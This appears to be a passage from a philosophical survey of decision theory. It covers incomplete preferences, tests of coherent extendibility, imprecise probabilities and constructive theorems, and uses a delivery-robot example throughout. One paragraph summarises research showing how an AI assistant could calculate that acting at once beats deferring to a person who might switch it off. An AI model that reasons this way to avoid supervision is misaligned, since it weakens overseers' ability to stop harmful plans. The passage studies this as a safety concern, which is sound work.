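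Jeffrey thinks real preferences are fragments of this kind. In his theory, agents rank propositions, roughly by how much they would welcome learning that each is true. In one of his examples, an agent would be more pleased to learn that C is true than that D is, and less disappointed to learn that C is false than that D is. The expected gain from learning whether a proposition is true must equal the expected loss, so C must be less probable than D. The ranking doesn't support a more exact conclusion. Jeffrey therefore identifies the agent's beliefs with the set of all probability functions that fit its preferences.

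### A test for finitely many comparisons

Suppose an agent has compared finitely many pairs of lotteries, each written as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. Each strict preference gives one difference, the preferred lottery minus the other, and each indifference gives two, one in each direction. Some utility function agrees with all the comparisons unless the differences can be given non-negative weights, with a positive weight on at least one strict preference, so that the weighted differences sum to zero.

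Such weights rule out a utility function. If one existed, the difference for every strict preference would have positive expected utility, and no comparison's difference would have negative expected utility. The weighted sum would then have positive expected utility, but it is a list of zeros, so its expected utility is zero. The converse is a *theorem of the alternative*, a type of result about linear inequalities that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn used in his work on utility. Its proof, like Sunehag and Hutter's, separates two convex sets with a hyperplane. A utility function ranks all lotteries over the outcomes in a way that obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so for lotteries, checking for such weights is exactly a test of coherent extendibility.

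The condition about strict preferences matters because an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies all four axioms. If an extension could turn strict preferences into ties, every agent's preferences could be extended to satisfy the axioms.

Suppose the forecast gives an even chance of rain. Taking the arcade is then lottery L1, which makes the parcel late for certain, and taking the park path is lottery L2, which gives even chances of "on time" and "damaged". The robot can also choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin, and this is lottery L3.

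| | on time (*a*) | late (*b*) | damaged (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| L3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| L3 − L1 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| L3 − L2 | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

If the robot compares only L1 and L2, any preference extends. It can prefer L1 because "late" is better than the midpoint between the other two outcomes, or L2 because "late" is worse than that midpoint. If it also compares L3 and prefers it to both, it fails the test because the last two rows sum to zero, even if its preferences are complete and transitive. Allowing for ties, there are 13 ways to rank three lotteries, and only three extend. L3 must come strictly between the other two, in either order, or all three must tie.

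Allais's examples show that as few as two comparisons can fail. In the version that Bradley gives, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–10 | Tickets 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| *g* | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| *f*′ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| *g*′ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer *f* to *g* but *g*′ to *f*′. Compared with *g*, *f* has a 0.01 lower probability of $0, a 0.10 higher probability of $1 million and a 0.09 lower probability of $5 million. Compared with *f*′, *g*′ has the same differences with their signs reversed. The two sets of differences cancel, so no utility function fits both preferences.

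Bradley describes a defence of these people that redefines the outcomes. Someone who turns down a certain million and ends up with nothing may feel regret that she would not feel after losing a long shot. If "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome, the differences no longer cancel and the preferences can be extended. But a theorist who may divide outcomes without limit can make any complete and transitive ranking pass the test, for example by giving every lottery its own outcomes. The test can therefore rule out such a ranking only if something other than the preferences determines which outcomes count as the same.

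The test is harder to apply to Savage's acts because the theorist has to find both probabilities and utilities. Expected utility multiplies the two, so the conditions are no longer linear. If the rewards are given, as in Sunehag and Hutter's contracts, only the probabilities are unknown and a linear test works again. A finite list of accepted contracts fits some probability function unless a combination of them with non-negative weights loses in every state, which is the Dutch book condition again.

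### What randomising adds

If an agent can randomise between its options with any odds, its option set is closed under mixture, or *convex*. In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor showed that such a set is all that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms on a *mixture set*, their name for any domain that is closed under mixing in the right way, then a function *V* represents those preferences and is linear:

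*V*(*pA* + (1−*p*)*B*) = *pV*(*A*) + (1−*p*)*V*(*B*).

The proof requires no preferences about lotteries outside the set, so the axioms govern only comparisons the agent could face. The robot's preference for L3 over both L1 and L2 now violates independence, because if L1 is at least as good as L2, replacing half of L1 with L2 cannot be an improvement.

When there are finitely many outcomes, a theorist can always extend *V* from the option set to all lotteries. The values it gives to outcomes that are certain are their utilities. (With infinitely many outcomes, a well-behaved extension may need further assumptions and tools such as the Hahn-Banach theorem.) If the chance of rain is 1/4 again, the park path has a 3/4 chance of "on time" and the cycle lane a 1/4 chance, with damage otherwise. Take one and a half times the park path's probabilities and subtract half of the cycle lane's. The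 result is a probability of 1 for "on time" and 0 for everything else. By linearity,

*u*(on time) = 3/2 · *V*(park path) − 1/2 · *V*(cycle lane).

If the park path is worth 3/4 and the cycle lane 1/4, guaranteed on-time delivery is worth 9/8 − 1/8 = 1. The robot can't produce that lottery, but its preferences among mixtures of its three routes determine the value of every lottery in the triangle, including this one.

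By contrast, the options of a robot that can mix only L1 and L2 form a line across the triangle. Suppose it prefers L1, and set *V*(L1) = 1 and *V*(L2) = 0. The utility of "late" is then 1, and the utilities of "on time" and "damaged" add up to zero. They could be 5 and −5, 0 and 0, or −5 and 5. The last pair describes a robot that wants its parcels damaged, which is consistent with its preferences over these mixtures. In general, if there are *n* outcomes and the option set has *d* dimensions, *n* − 1 − *d* utilities remain free once the zero and unit are fixed, provided the agent is not indifferent between all its options.

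### Extensions that disagree

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose snow is possible as well as rain and dry weather, and a customer offers the robot the contract (1, −1, 0), which pays 1 if it rains, costs 1 if it stays dry and pays nothing if it snows. The robot is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so it must think rain and dry weather equally probable. Its probabilities for rain, dry weather and snow are (*t*, *t*, 1−2*t*), where *t* can be any number from 0 to 1/2.

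Nobody has offered the robot the contract (1, 0, −1), which pays in the rain and costs in the snow. That contract is worth

*t* − (1 − 2*t*) = 3*t* − 1,

so the robot should accept it if *t* is above 1/3 and refuse it if *t* is below 1/3. If *t* is 0.4, the contract is worth 0.2, and if *t* is 0.2, it is worth −0.4. Both verdicts belong to extensions that fit everything the robot has chosen so far.

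Financial economists face the same problem in *incomplete markets*, where traders cannot buy every pattern of payments across states. Suppose a market sells a guaranteed payment of 1 at a price of 1, and the contract (1, −1, 0) at a price of 0. One of each pays (2, 0, 1), so that combination must cost 1 even if nobody sells it as a single product. The traded assets *span* all the patterns that traders can build by combining them. The contract (1, 0, −1) is outside the span, so the existing prices only set bounds on its price. Half a unit of each traded asset costs 1/2 and pays (1, 0, 1/2), which is never less than the new contract pays, so nobody should pay more than 1/2 for the contract. The lowest price is −1, because the contract's owner never loses more than 1 in any state. These bounds are also the values of 3*t* − 1 when *t* is 1/2 and when *t* is 0.

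A new option helps determine *t* only if it lies outside the span of the two traded assets. A thousand more contracts built from those assets would leave *t* unknown, whereas the robot's exact price for a single contract outside their span would determine it. The comparison with markets shows how far the available contracts constrain the missing ones, but not that the resulting numbers are beliefs, because market prices also depend on how much traders value money in each state. Baccelli described this confusion between probability and state-dependent utility.

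### Filling in the gaps or leaving them open

An agent whose preferences can be extended in several ways could choose one extension and act on it, or treat them all as acceptable. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that incomplete preferences are so common in ordinary life that decision theory should offer some guidance to people who have them. The usual proposal is to represent an agent by a set of probability functions and a set of utility functions, though people disagree about what these sets mean.

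In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) distinguishes *imprecise* probabilities from *indeterminate* ones. An agent's probabilities are imprecise if it has a single probability function that nobody, perhaps not even the agent, has measured exactly. They are indeterminate if the agent regards several functions as permissible for calculating expected utility, perhaps because the evidence does not justify choosing between them. Levi holds that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes have indeterminate probabilities, and he allows utilities to be indeterminate too. Jeffrey thought Levi's account of belief looked the same as his own, but Levi replied that Jeffrey had confused imprecision with indeterminacy.

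Their disagreement affects which choices count as mistakes. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose I over II and IV over III. If these choices express strict preferences, they fail the extension test, because I − II is (100, −100, 0) and IV − III is (−100, 100, 0). Levi denies that the choices have to express preferences. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If it is below 1/3, I is better than II and III is better than IV. If it is above 1/3, both rankings reverse. All four bets are therefore *E-admissible*, meaning that each is the best one available according to at least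 one permissible probability function. The person may then decide on other grounds, such as caution, which favours I and IV. On this interpretation, she has no preference within either pair that could fail the extension test.

A set of functions also keeps information that separate ranges for each state would lose. In the snow example, the probabilities of rain and of dry weather each range from 0 to 1/2. If we knew only these ranges, the contract (1, −1, 0) might be worth anything from −1/2 to 1/2. But the two probabilities are equal in every function in the set, so the contract is worth exactly zero.

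Assigning weights to the members of the set closes the gap. If every value of *t* between 0 and 1/2 has equal weight, the average is 1/4, and the robot will value every contract as if its probabilities were (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Jeffrey credits this point to the statistician I. J. Good. He also accepts Good's complaint that a set has artificially sharp boundaries, because every function is either fully in or fully out.

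Recent work on AI safety gives a practical reason for leaving some comparisons open. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, without letting them say they cannot compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a person who cannot compare the answers will seem irrational to a system that learns from her choices, because she may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. If the system treats both choices as strict preferences, they contradict each other, so no utility function fits both.

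Benavoli and colleagues study an AI assistant that tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn what that utility is. The assistant can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can let the plan go ahead or switch the assistant off. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the plan helping her, which is worth 1, and a 10% probability to the plan harming her, which is worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8. Deferring to someone who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.9, because she would stop a harmful plan. If she judges wrongly one time in five, deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the assistant does better by acting at once. An assistant that mistakes incomparability for error may therefore have less reason to accept supervision.

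The proposed remedy is to let people keep both options and to learn several utility functions from their choices. In a simulated example, one option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on two utility functions and another scores 7.25 and 1.79, so the simulated person chooses the first, which is higher on both. A third option scores 9.1 and 8.88. It is slightly worse than the first on one function and much better on the other, so the person keeps both. From 100 choices, the system recovered two utility functions that produce the same choices as the person's. This supports leaving a person's comparisons open when she has no view, but it doesn't show that an AI agent should leave open its own comparisons of prospects it will never meet.

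An agent that leaves comparisons open still has to act, and Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules it could use, E-admissibility and *maximality*. Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative is better according to every function in the set. Suppose the robot's probability of rain can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and it values "on time" at 1, "late" at 0.4 and "damaged" at 0. Whatever the probability of rain, either the park path or the cycle lane has an expected utility of at least 1/2, which is more than the arcade's 0.4, so the arcade is not E-admissible. But each quick route has an expected utility of only 1/4 at its least favourable probability of rain, so neither is better than the arcade according to every function, and maximality permits the arcade. If the robot can choose between the quick routes by tossing a fair coin, its expected utility is 1/2 whatever the probability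 of rain. The coin toss is then better than the arcade according to every function, so maximality rejects the arcade too.

Some philosophers think leaving probabilities open is a mistake. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga imagines offering an agent two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if a hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, and bet B does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. An agent with a single probability for the hypothesis will accept A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. An agent whose probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 may reject A and then reject B, because each refusal is best according to some probability function in its set.

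If the agent knows that both bets are coming, it can treat them as one decision with four options. Accepting both is then $5 better than rejecting both according to every function, so neither rule allows the agent to reject both. If it decides on each bet separately, it can end up rejecting both. Choosing a single function, even arbitrarily, would prevent this without any planning, since every value in the range leads the agent to accept at least one bet. Levi holds that an agent need not use the same function in separate decisions. Elga's bets are a good reason to act on one extension across a series of decisions, but they are not evidence for one extension over another.

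### Comparisons the agent never faces

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people hold that rationality makes demands only on the judgements an agent actually has. Someone who takes this strictly could reject coherent extendibility as well as the full domain, and deny that it matters whether an agent's preferences extend to prospects that nobody will offer it.

The agent in Allais's example, which prefers *f* to *g* and *g*′ to *f*′, makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose it makes no other comparisons. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom connects these two only through a third comparison, between $1 million for certain and a lottery *X* that pays $5 million with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Both *f* and *g* give a 0.9 chance of $1 million. With the remaining 0.1, *f* gives $1 million and *g* gives *X*. The lotteries *f*′ and *g*′ are the same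 except that the 0.9 chance is of nothing. By independence, an agent that prefers *f* to *g* must prefer $1 million to *X*, and an agent that prefers *g*′ to *f*′ must prefer *X* to $1 million. If it never compares the two, it has not directly broken the axiom. (Savage's sure-thing principle applies to acts, and does rule out the pattern directly once the tickets are the states.)

A defender of extendibility can reply that the fault is in the two preferences the agent already has. The agent is free to have no opinion about $1 million and *X*, but any opinion it formed, including indifference, would require it to abandon one of those preferences. Someone who gives two incompatible claims, A and B, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 is in the same position. Her numbers are wrong even if nobody asks her about "A and B".

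This reply assumes that the axioms apply to judgements the agent might form as well as to those it has, which the objector denies. We can make a more practical argument by treating the weights in the test as probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent will choose between *f* and *g* or between *f*′ and *g*′. If the agent gets its preferred lottery whichever way the coin lands, its overall chances are 0.455 of nothing, 0.5 of $1 million and 0.045 of $5 million. If it gets the other lottery whichever way the coin lands, its overall chances are the same. So an agent that pays a small fee for its preferred lottery after either result doesn't improve its overall chances. Every failure of the test has a similar interpretation, because we can scale the weights to add up to 1 and use them as the probabilities of facing each comparison.

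But the argument works only at those odds. If the coin lands heads three times in four, the two overall lotteries are no longer the same, and the agent may get something it wants for its fees. An agent that never meets a suitable series of choices loses nothing by failing the requirement, so this argument, like the one for the full domain, is weaker for an agent with a fixed job. The requirement is also easiest to meet for agents with the fewest options. A robot that compares only L1 and L2 meets it whatever it prefers, and can fail only if it compares further lotteries whose differences can cancel.

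## The case for theorems that need fewer acts

If an agent's preferences only have to be extendible, the agent doesn't need preferences over most of Savage's acts. The theorist still needs those acts, though, including impossible ones such as an act that results in arriving on a dry day when it is raining. Some decision theorists want a theorem that doesn't require such acts. One group keeps Savage's states and outcomes and proves a similar theorem from a smaller set of acts. Another group starts from a description of what the agent can choose and constructs the states and outcomes afterwards.

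### Outcomes that can occur in only one state

In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu (2015) set out to remove the assumption that every outcome has its own constant act. One outcome in Savage's omelet example is a good six-egg omelet. Its constant act would have to produce that omelet even when one of the six eggs is rotten. Savage also describes a woman who must buy either a tennis racket or a bathing suit for a picnic without knowing whether it will be near water. He insisted that the outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while her friends swim, rather than the racket and the suit themselves, whose value depends on the location. The constant act for the swim would have her enjoy it even while she sits on the beach with the racket.

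A theorist could replace each outcome with a sum of money that the agent values equally, since people can receive money in any state. Gaifman and Liu reject this substitution because the appeal of Savage's system is that it can be used to evaluate things other than money and goods.

Gaifman and Liu notice that Savage's proof uses constant acts in two stages. The first stage derives probabilities and needs only two constant acts, a better one, *c*₁, and a worse one, *c*₀. The second stage derives utilities and needs a constant act for every outcome. They keep the first stage and replace the second.

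1. The agent ranks bets that yield *c*₁ if some event happens and *c*₀ if it does not. Given P1 to P6, this ranking fixes a single probability for every event.
2. Take any act *f* that is no better than *c*₁ and no worse than *c*₀. There is an event *E* such that the agent is indifferent between *f* and the bet on *E*. The probability of *E* is the utility of *f*.
3. To value an outcome *x* on an event *P*, take the act that yields *x* if *P* happens and *c*₀ otherwise. Its utility divided by the probability of *P* is *u*(*P*, *x*), the utility of *x* given *P*.
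4. If *f* yields *x*₁ on event *P*₁, *x*₂ on *P*₂ and so on, its utility is Σ *μ*(*P*ᵢ) · *u*(*P*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ), where *μ* is the probability from the first step.

Suppose the cook gives the sixth egg a 0.8 probability of being good, and she is indifferent between a bet on an event of probability 0.6 and an act that yields the six-egg omelet if the egg is good and *c*₀ otherwise. The omelet's utility, given a good egg, is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and we can calculate this without asking her what a six-egg omelet would be worth if the egg were rotten.

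Gaifman and Liu omit the proof of the last step, but the sure-thing principle explains why it works when every outcome lies between the two constant acts. The theorist can replace what *f* yields on *P*₁ with an equally good bet inside *P*₁, whatever *f* yields elsewhere. After replacing every part of *f*, the theorist has one large bet, whose probability is the sum of the smaller bets' probabilities.

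The utilities are *context-dependent* because *u* depends on an event as well as an outcome. Gaifman and Liu are inconsistent about how much the context matters. In their main text, they state that an outcome's utility is the same for every event of positive probability. But in a footnote, they allow two acts to differ in value even if both yield the same outcomes with the same probabilities, because the outcomes occur in different states. The footnote fits the axioms better, because state neutrality compares outcomes through their constant acts and so cannot constrain an outcome that has no constant act.

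The best argument for constant acts was that without them, any probability of rain would fit the robot's preferences. Gaifman and Liu reply that two constant acts are enough. Their probabilities are unique only if the difference in value between the prizes those two acts give is the same in every state, so the problem Baccelli raised remains. But finding two outcomes that matter equally in all states is easier than assuming that every outcome does.

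### Which acts remain

Gaifman and Liu need only *simple* acts, which have finitely many outcomes. Savage wanted expected utilities for acts whose outcomes vary continuously, so he needed all the constant acts. Gaifman and Liu doubt that any human decision requires acts with continuously varying outcomes. Leaving those acts out also prevents the ties in Li's theorem, since dominance holds for simple acts.

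Their theory also excludes acts that put an outcome in a state where it cannot occur. In the omelet problem, three of the six outcomes can occur if the egg is good and the other three if it is rotten. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 of the 36 acts, of which the cook can perform three. One she cannot perform is to break the egg into the bowl if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten, because she would need to know beforehand which it was.

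The theory removes acts that make no sense, but this helps the delivery robot less, because all three of its outcomes can occur in both kinds of weather. Gaifman and Liu define a cut-and-paste operation that combines any two acts along any event. Combining the cycle lane in the rain with the park path in the dry gives guaranteed delivery on time, which is the constant act the robot lacks. If the set of acts is closed under this operation, it contains all nine acts again, so the theory still includes many that the agent cannot perform.

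P6 still requires infinitely many acts. Savage's proof also requires a collection of events that contains the union of any infinite sequence of its members. Gaifman and Liu announce a second, harder result that drops this requirement and needs only a countable collection of events, but they leave its proof to a longer paper. The events that an agent can settle with a finite number of coin tosses form such a collection. If the coin is fair, none of these events has a probability of exactly 1/3, but some have probabilities as close to 1/3 as anyone likes.

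A smaller problem affects the robot directly. Suppose it can drive into the river, so that it has two constant acts, "late" for *c*₁ and "damaged" for *c*₀. "On time" is better than both. For an act *f* that is better than *c*₁, Gaifman and Liu look for an event *E* such that getting *f* if *E* happens, and *c*₀ otherwise, is exactly as good as *c*₁. They then set the utility of *f* at 1/*μ*(*E*), but this number can depend on which *E* they choose. If rain has probability 1/4 and, in either weather, "on time" is worth 2, "late" 1 and "damaged" 0, then the park path, which is on time when dry and ruins the parcel in the rain, has an expected utility of 3/2. When *E* consists of dry states with a total probability of 1/2, the method gives the path a utility of 2. Adding all the rainy states to *E* doesn't change the outcome in any state, because the parcel is damaged in the rain either way,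 but it raises the probability of *E* to 3/4 and lowers the utility to 4/3. The theorist can get 3/2 by including the same share of the rainy and the dry states in *E*, for instance with a separate random device that gives *E* a probability of 2/3. The problem disappears if *c*₁ is the best thing available in every state, but a robot that cannot guarantee on-time delivery has no such act.

### Replacing parts of an act with a constant

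*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (Cassese 2023) does not even assume that the agent ranks all simple acts. It requires two constant acts, one better than the other, and it must be possible to replace certain parts of any act with either of them. These parts are the events on which some act does better than a given level, and the complements of those events. Replacing a part with the better constant must be at least as good as replacing it with the worse one.

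The robot that can drive into the river has four options: the park path, the cycle lane, the arcade and the river. Replacing parts of these with "late" or "damaged" produces four more acts, such as on time in the dry and late in the rain. Cassese's theorem therefore needs eight of the nine conceivable acts. The ninth, on time in any weather, is the one the robot has most reason to want, but the theorem doesn't need it because a replacement can't add an on-time delivery.

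The theorem takes as given a function *u* that assigns utilities to outcomes and a function *V* that assigns values to acts. Cassese suggests that this suits cases in which one party chooses acts and another judges the results. A robot that values its routes and a designer who sets its rewards are one such case. The question is whether the two functions are compatible.

They do if they are *coherent*. A gamble, in Cassese's sense, gives finitely many acts weights that add up to at most 1. *V* and *u* are coherent if, whenever one gamble has at least as much average utility as another in every state, it also has at least as high an average value. For the robot, equal weights on the park path and the cycle lane give an average utility of 1 whether it rains or not, the same as the arcade. Coherence therefore requires the values of the two quick routes to average 1. If the robot values the park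 path at 1.5, it must value the cycle lane at 0.5. If it valued them at 1.5 and 0.8, no probability of rain would explain both numbers.

Cassese proves that *V* and *u* are coherent exactly when

*V*(*f*) = Φ(*u*(*f*)) + ∫ *u*(*f*) d*m*,

where *m* is a finitely additive probability. The integral is the expected utility of *f*. The extra term Φ, which Cassese calls a bubble in preferences, is zero for every act whose utility is bounded, so it never arises for a robot with three outcomes. It can arise here because there are fewer acts. In Savage's system the full domain forces utility to be bounded, whereas Cassese's smaller set of acts permits outcomes of unlimited value. A continuity axiom removes the bubble.

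Both *m* and Φ are unique, but this depends on Cassese's assumptions. *V* gives numbers, which contain more information than a ranking, and *u* is assumed to give each outcome the same utility in every state. For an agent that only ranks its acts, Cassese shows that some *V* that agrees with the ranking is coherent with *u* if and only if a condition resembling the absence of arbitrage holds. In finance, arbitrage is a combination of trades that makes money without risk. If a designer supplies the utilities, only the probabilities remain to be found, as with Sunehag and Hutter's contracts.

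The robot has the routes it would need for the four acts that Cassese adds, but it can't perform them because it doesn't know the weather before it chooses. A robot that knew the weather could also guarantee on-time delivery, by taking the cycle lane in the rain and the park path in the dry.

### Options as programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) build such information into the options. They point out that people choose between things like buying 100 shares of IBM and leaving the money in the bank, not between functions from states to outcomes, and that people make plans that depend on what they find out. They therefore treat each option as a short program.

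The language has a finite set of *primitive choices*, such as the robot's three routes, and a finite set of *primitive tests*, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. Tests can be combined with "and" and "not". If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are programs, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*" is also a program. A richer version also allows randomising between programs with any odds.

An *atom* is a full set of answers to the primitive tests. With *n* tests there are 2ⁿ atoms, and a program that doesn't randomise amounts to a function from atoms to primitive choices. Suppose the robot can read a forecast that predicts either rain or dry weather. The program "if the forecast is rain then cycle lane else park path" assigns one route to each of two atoms. With three routes there are 3² = 9 such functions, or 3⁴ = 81 if there is a second test, and in both cases the robot can carry out all of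 them.

If we treat atoms as states and routes as outcomes, this robot has a complete option set. Any agent that can run a test and each of two programs can also run the program that uses the test to choose between them, so the approach suits software well. But the agent must be able to run the tests before it acts. One test that Blume and colleagues give as an example is whether the economy will be strong next year. Nobody can carry out a plan today that depends on the answer, so a language with such tests contains options that are no more available than Savage's acts.

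Their theorem applies to whatever set of programs the agent has preferences about, even if those are only the programs in one decision problem.

### The cancellation axiom

With so few options, the usual independence axioms may have too little to apply to. Blume and colleagues replace them with an axiom called *cancellation*, which goes back to work on measurement in the 1960s and 1970s. For ordinary acts, it applies to two lists of acts of equal length, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, that yield the same outcomes the same number of times in every state. If the agent finds each of *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ at least as good as the act in the same position on the other list, it must find *b*ₙ at least as good as *a*ₙ.

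Blume and colleagues give an example with two states and three outcomes, which we can translate into deliveries. An agent has these three preferences:

| Preferred act | Rejected act |
|---|---|
| on time in the rain, late in the dry | late in the rain, on time in the dry |
| late in the rain, damaged in the dry | damaged in the rain, late in the dry |
| damaged in the rain, on time in the dry (park path) | on time in the rain, damaged in the dry (cycle lane) |

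In the rain, each column contains one delivery on time, one late and one damaged, and the same is true in the dry. Given the first two preferences, cancellation requires the agent to find the cycle lane at least as good as the park path, but the agent prefers the park path.

These three preferences conflict if an act's value is the sum of what its outcomes contribute in each kind of weather. The first preference implies that being on time instead of late matters more in the rain than in the dry. The second implies the same about being late instead of damaged. Together they imply that being on time instead of damaged matters more in the rain, but the third preference implies the opposite. Blume and colleagues give a complete, transitive ranking of all nine acts that includes these preferences and satisfies the principle behind Savage's sure-thing axiom. Cancellation is therefore stronger than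 those conditions together.

For programs, atoms replace states and primitive choices replace outcomes. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's complete preferences over a set of programs satisfy cancellation if and only if they have an expected utility representation. The theorist doesn't supply any part of this representation in advance. It consists of finite sets of states and outcomes, a probability, a utility function and a way of reading each program as a function from states to outcomes, such that expected utility ranks the programs as the agent does.

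The theorem also covers incomplete preferences if it assumes a stronger form of cancellation. The agent then finds one program at least as good as another when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every probability-utility pair in a set. Each state must now specify a way of completing the agent's preferences as well as an atom, so an agent that cannot compare two programs behaves as though it were uncertain about its own ranking.

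### What the programs leave undetermined

The theorem establishes that a representation exists but does not make it unique. Suppose an agent has two primitive choices, *a* and *b*, and one test, *t*. Up to equivalence it has four programs, which it ranks as follows, from best to worst:

1. *a*
2. if *t* then *a* else *b*
3. if *t* then *b* else *a*
4. *b*

Suppose *a* always leads to one outcome and *b* to another. Any utility function that ranks the first outcome higher will fit, together with any probability of *t* above 1/2. Blume and colleagues warn that in such cases "the set of actions is not rich enough to determine the probability and utility". Suppose somebody offers the agent a contract that pays 1 when *t* is true and costs 2 when *t* is false. The contract is worth 0.51 − 0.98 = −0.47 if the agent gives *t* a probability of 0.51, and 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 if it gives *t* a probability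 of 0.99. We cannot tell from the agent's full set of programs whether it should accept.

A deeper ambiguity comes from the proof, and it would remain even with a much larger set of programs. Blume and colleagues first find numbers for how much each primitive choice contributes at each atom, which gives a state-dependent utility. They then redefine the outcomes so that utility no longer depends on the state. For the robot, taking the park path when the forecast is dry can count as a different outcome from taking it when the forecast is rain. If the first contributes 3/4 to a program's value, the theorist can give a dry forecast a probability of 3/4 and the outcome a utility of 1, or a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 3/2. The same reweighting made Savage's probabilities depend on an assumption about utility, and nothing rules it out here.

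If the agent can randomise between programs with any odds and has complete preferences, the expected utility of each program is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. However, different combinations of probability and utility can still produce the same expected utilities.

A designer may want to fix the outcomes beforehand, for instance as sums of money. Blume and colleagues prove a theorem for this case too, but it requires randomising, a best and a worst outcome, and a ranking of outcomes and mixtures of outcomes that does not change with the test results. It also counts each outcome as a primitive choice, so the agent again needs a constant act for every outcome, in the form of a program that simply yields that outcome. Blume and colleagues have no such theorem for programs without randomising, and they expect one to be hard to find, for much the same reasons that Savage's framework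 is hard to restrict to finitely many acts.

The approach can represent agents whose choices depend on how options are described, which is not possible with Savage's acts. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some learned how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment at various stages, and others learned how many die. The figures were equivalent, but 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second. If options are functions from states to outcomes, both descriptions of a treatment refer to the same option, so an agent cannot rank them differently. In a language of tests, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate tests, and an agent has to treat them alike only if its own theory of the world connects them. Blume and colleagues extend this to agents that miss logical equivalences, such as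 two complicated conditions that always have the same answer. A software agent that reacts to the wording of a request could therefore still have an expected-utility representation.

### Instructions that leave something open

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, the tests have internal structure but the primitive choices are just labels. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the choices in the same language as the tests. Its primitive actions have the form do(*φ*), which means making the statement *φ* true. An action can be conditional, as in "if the economy is healthy, raise the minimum wage to $15".

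Such an instruction does not specify everything that will happen. Raising the minimum wage, for example, might close businesses or speed up automation. Bjorndahl and Halpern determine the rest with a *selection function*, which Robert Stalnaker introduced to explain statements about what would have happened. For each state and each statement *φ*, the function picks one state in which *φ* is true, intuitively the one closest to the original state. The action do(*φ*) takes the agent to that state, so states and outcomes are the same things.

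The theorist also derives the selection function from the agent's preferences. Suppose the robot's language can describe two facts, whether the parcel has been delivered and whether it is dry. "Deliver the parcel" leaves open whether it arrives dry. If the robot starts with a dry parcel and is indifferent between "deliver it dry or deliver it wet" and "deliver it dry", then dry delivery counts as closer. The method works only where the agent cares about the difference. If the robot is indifferent between wet and dry deliveries, it will be indifferent between all these instructions, and the theorist has to choose an order arbitrarily.

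The theorem assumes complete preferences and four axioms. The first is cancellation. The second is that making something true when it is already true is as good as doing nothing. The third is that in any fully described situation, an ambiguous instruction is equivalent to one of its more specific readings. The fourth is that closeness is transitive. An agent that meets these assumptions behaves as if it used a selection function to make each instruction definite and then maximised expected utility.

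In one respect this requires more of the agent than Blume and colleagues do, because the primitive actions must include do(*φ*) for every atom and for every pair of atoms joined by "or". Two facts give 4 atoms and 6 pairs, while ten give 1,024 atoms and 523,776 pairs. An instruction to bring about an atom is also very demanding, because an atom settles every fact in the language. If rain is one of the facts, the robot must have preferences about an action that delivers the parcel dry and stops the rain. Bringing about the same atom from every starting point is close to a constant act. Bjorndahl and Halpern ask whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

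Their later theorem avoids this assumption. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, add actions of the form "first *α*, then *β*". For example, an agent can ring a doorbell and then ring again if nobody answers. Each action is a function from states to states, so a sequence applies one function after another. A complete and transitive ranking of these actions has an expected-utility representation if it satisfies a suitable form of cancellation, and the primitive instructions can come from any finite list of statements that could be true. However, the ranking has to cover infinitely many actions, because sequences can be of any length. The theorem also drops the other three axioms, so it does not ensure that an instruction to do what is already done leaves things as they are. Bjorndahl and Halpern expect that further axioms could restore such properties.

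This version comes closest to describing a software agent that receives a series of instructions, but the match is imperfect. The language has no loops such as "keep trying until it works", which are common in real programs and may never stop. Cancellation also makes an agent indifferent between logically equivalent instructions, so it must value "deliver the parcel and keep it dry" exactly as it values "keep the parcel dry and deliver it". Bjorndahl and Halpern concede that cancellation is powerful but not very intuitive, and they would like to break it into simpler axioms.

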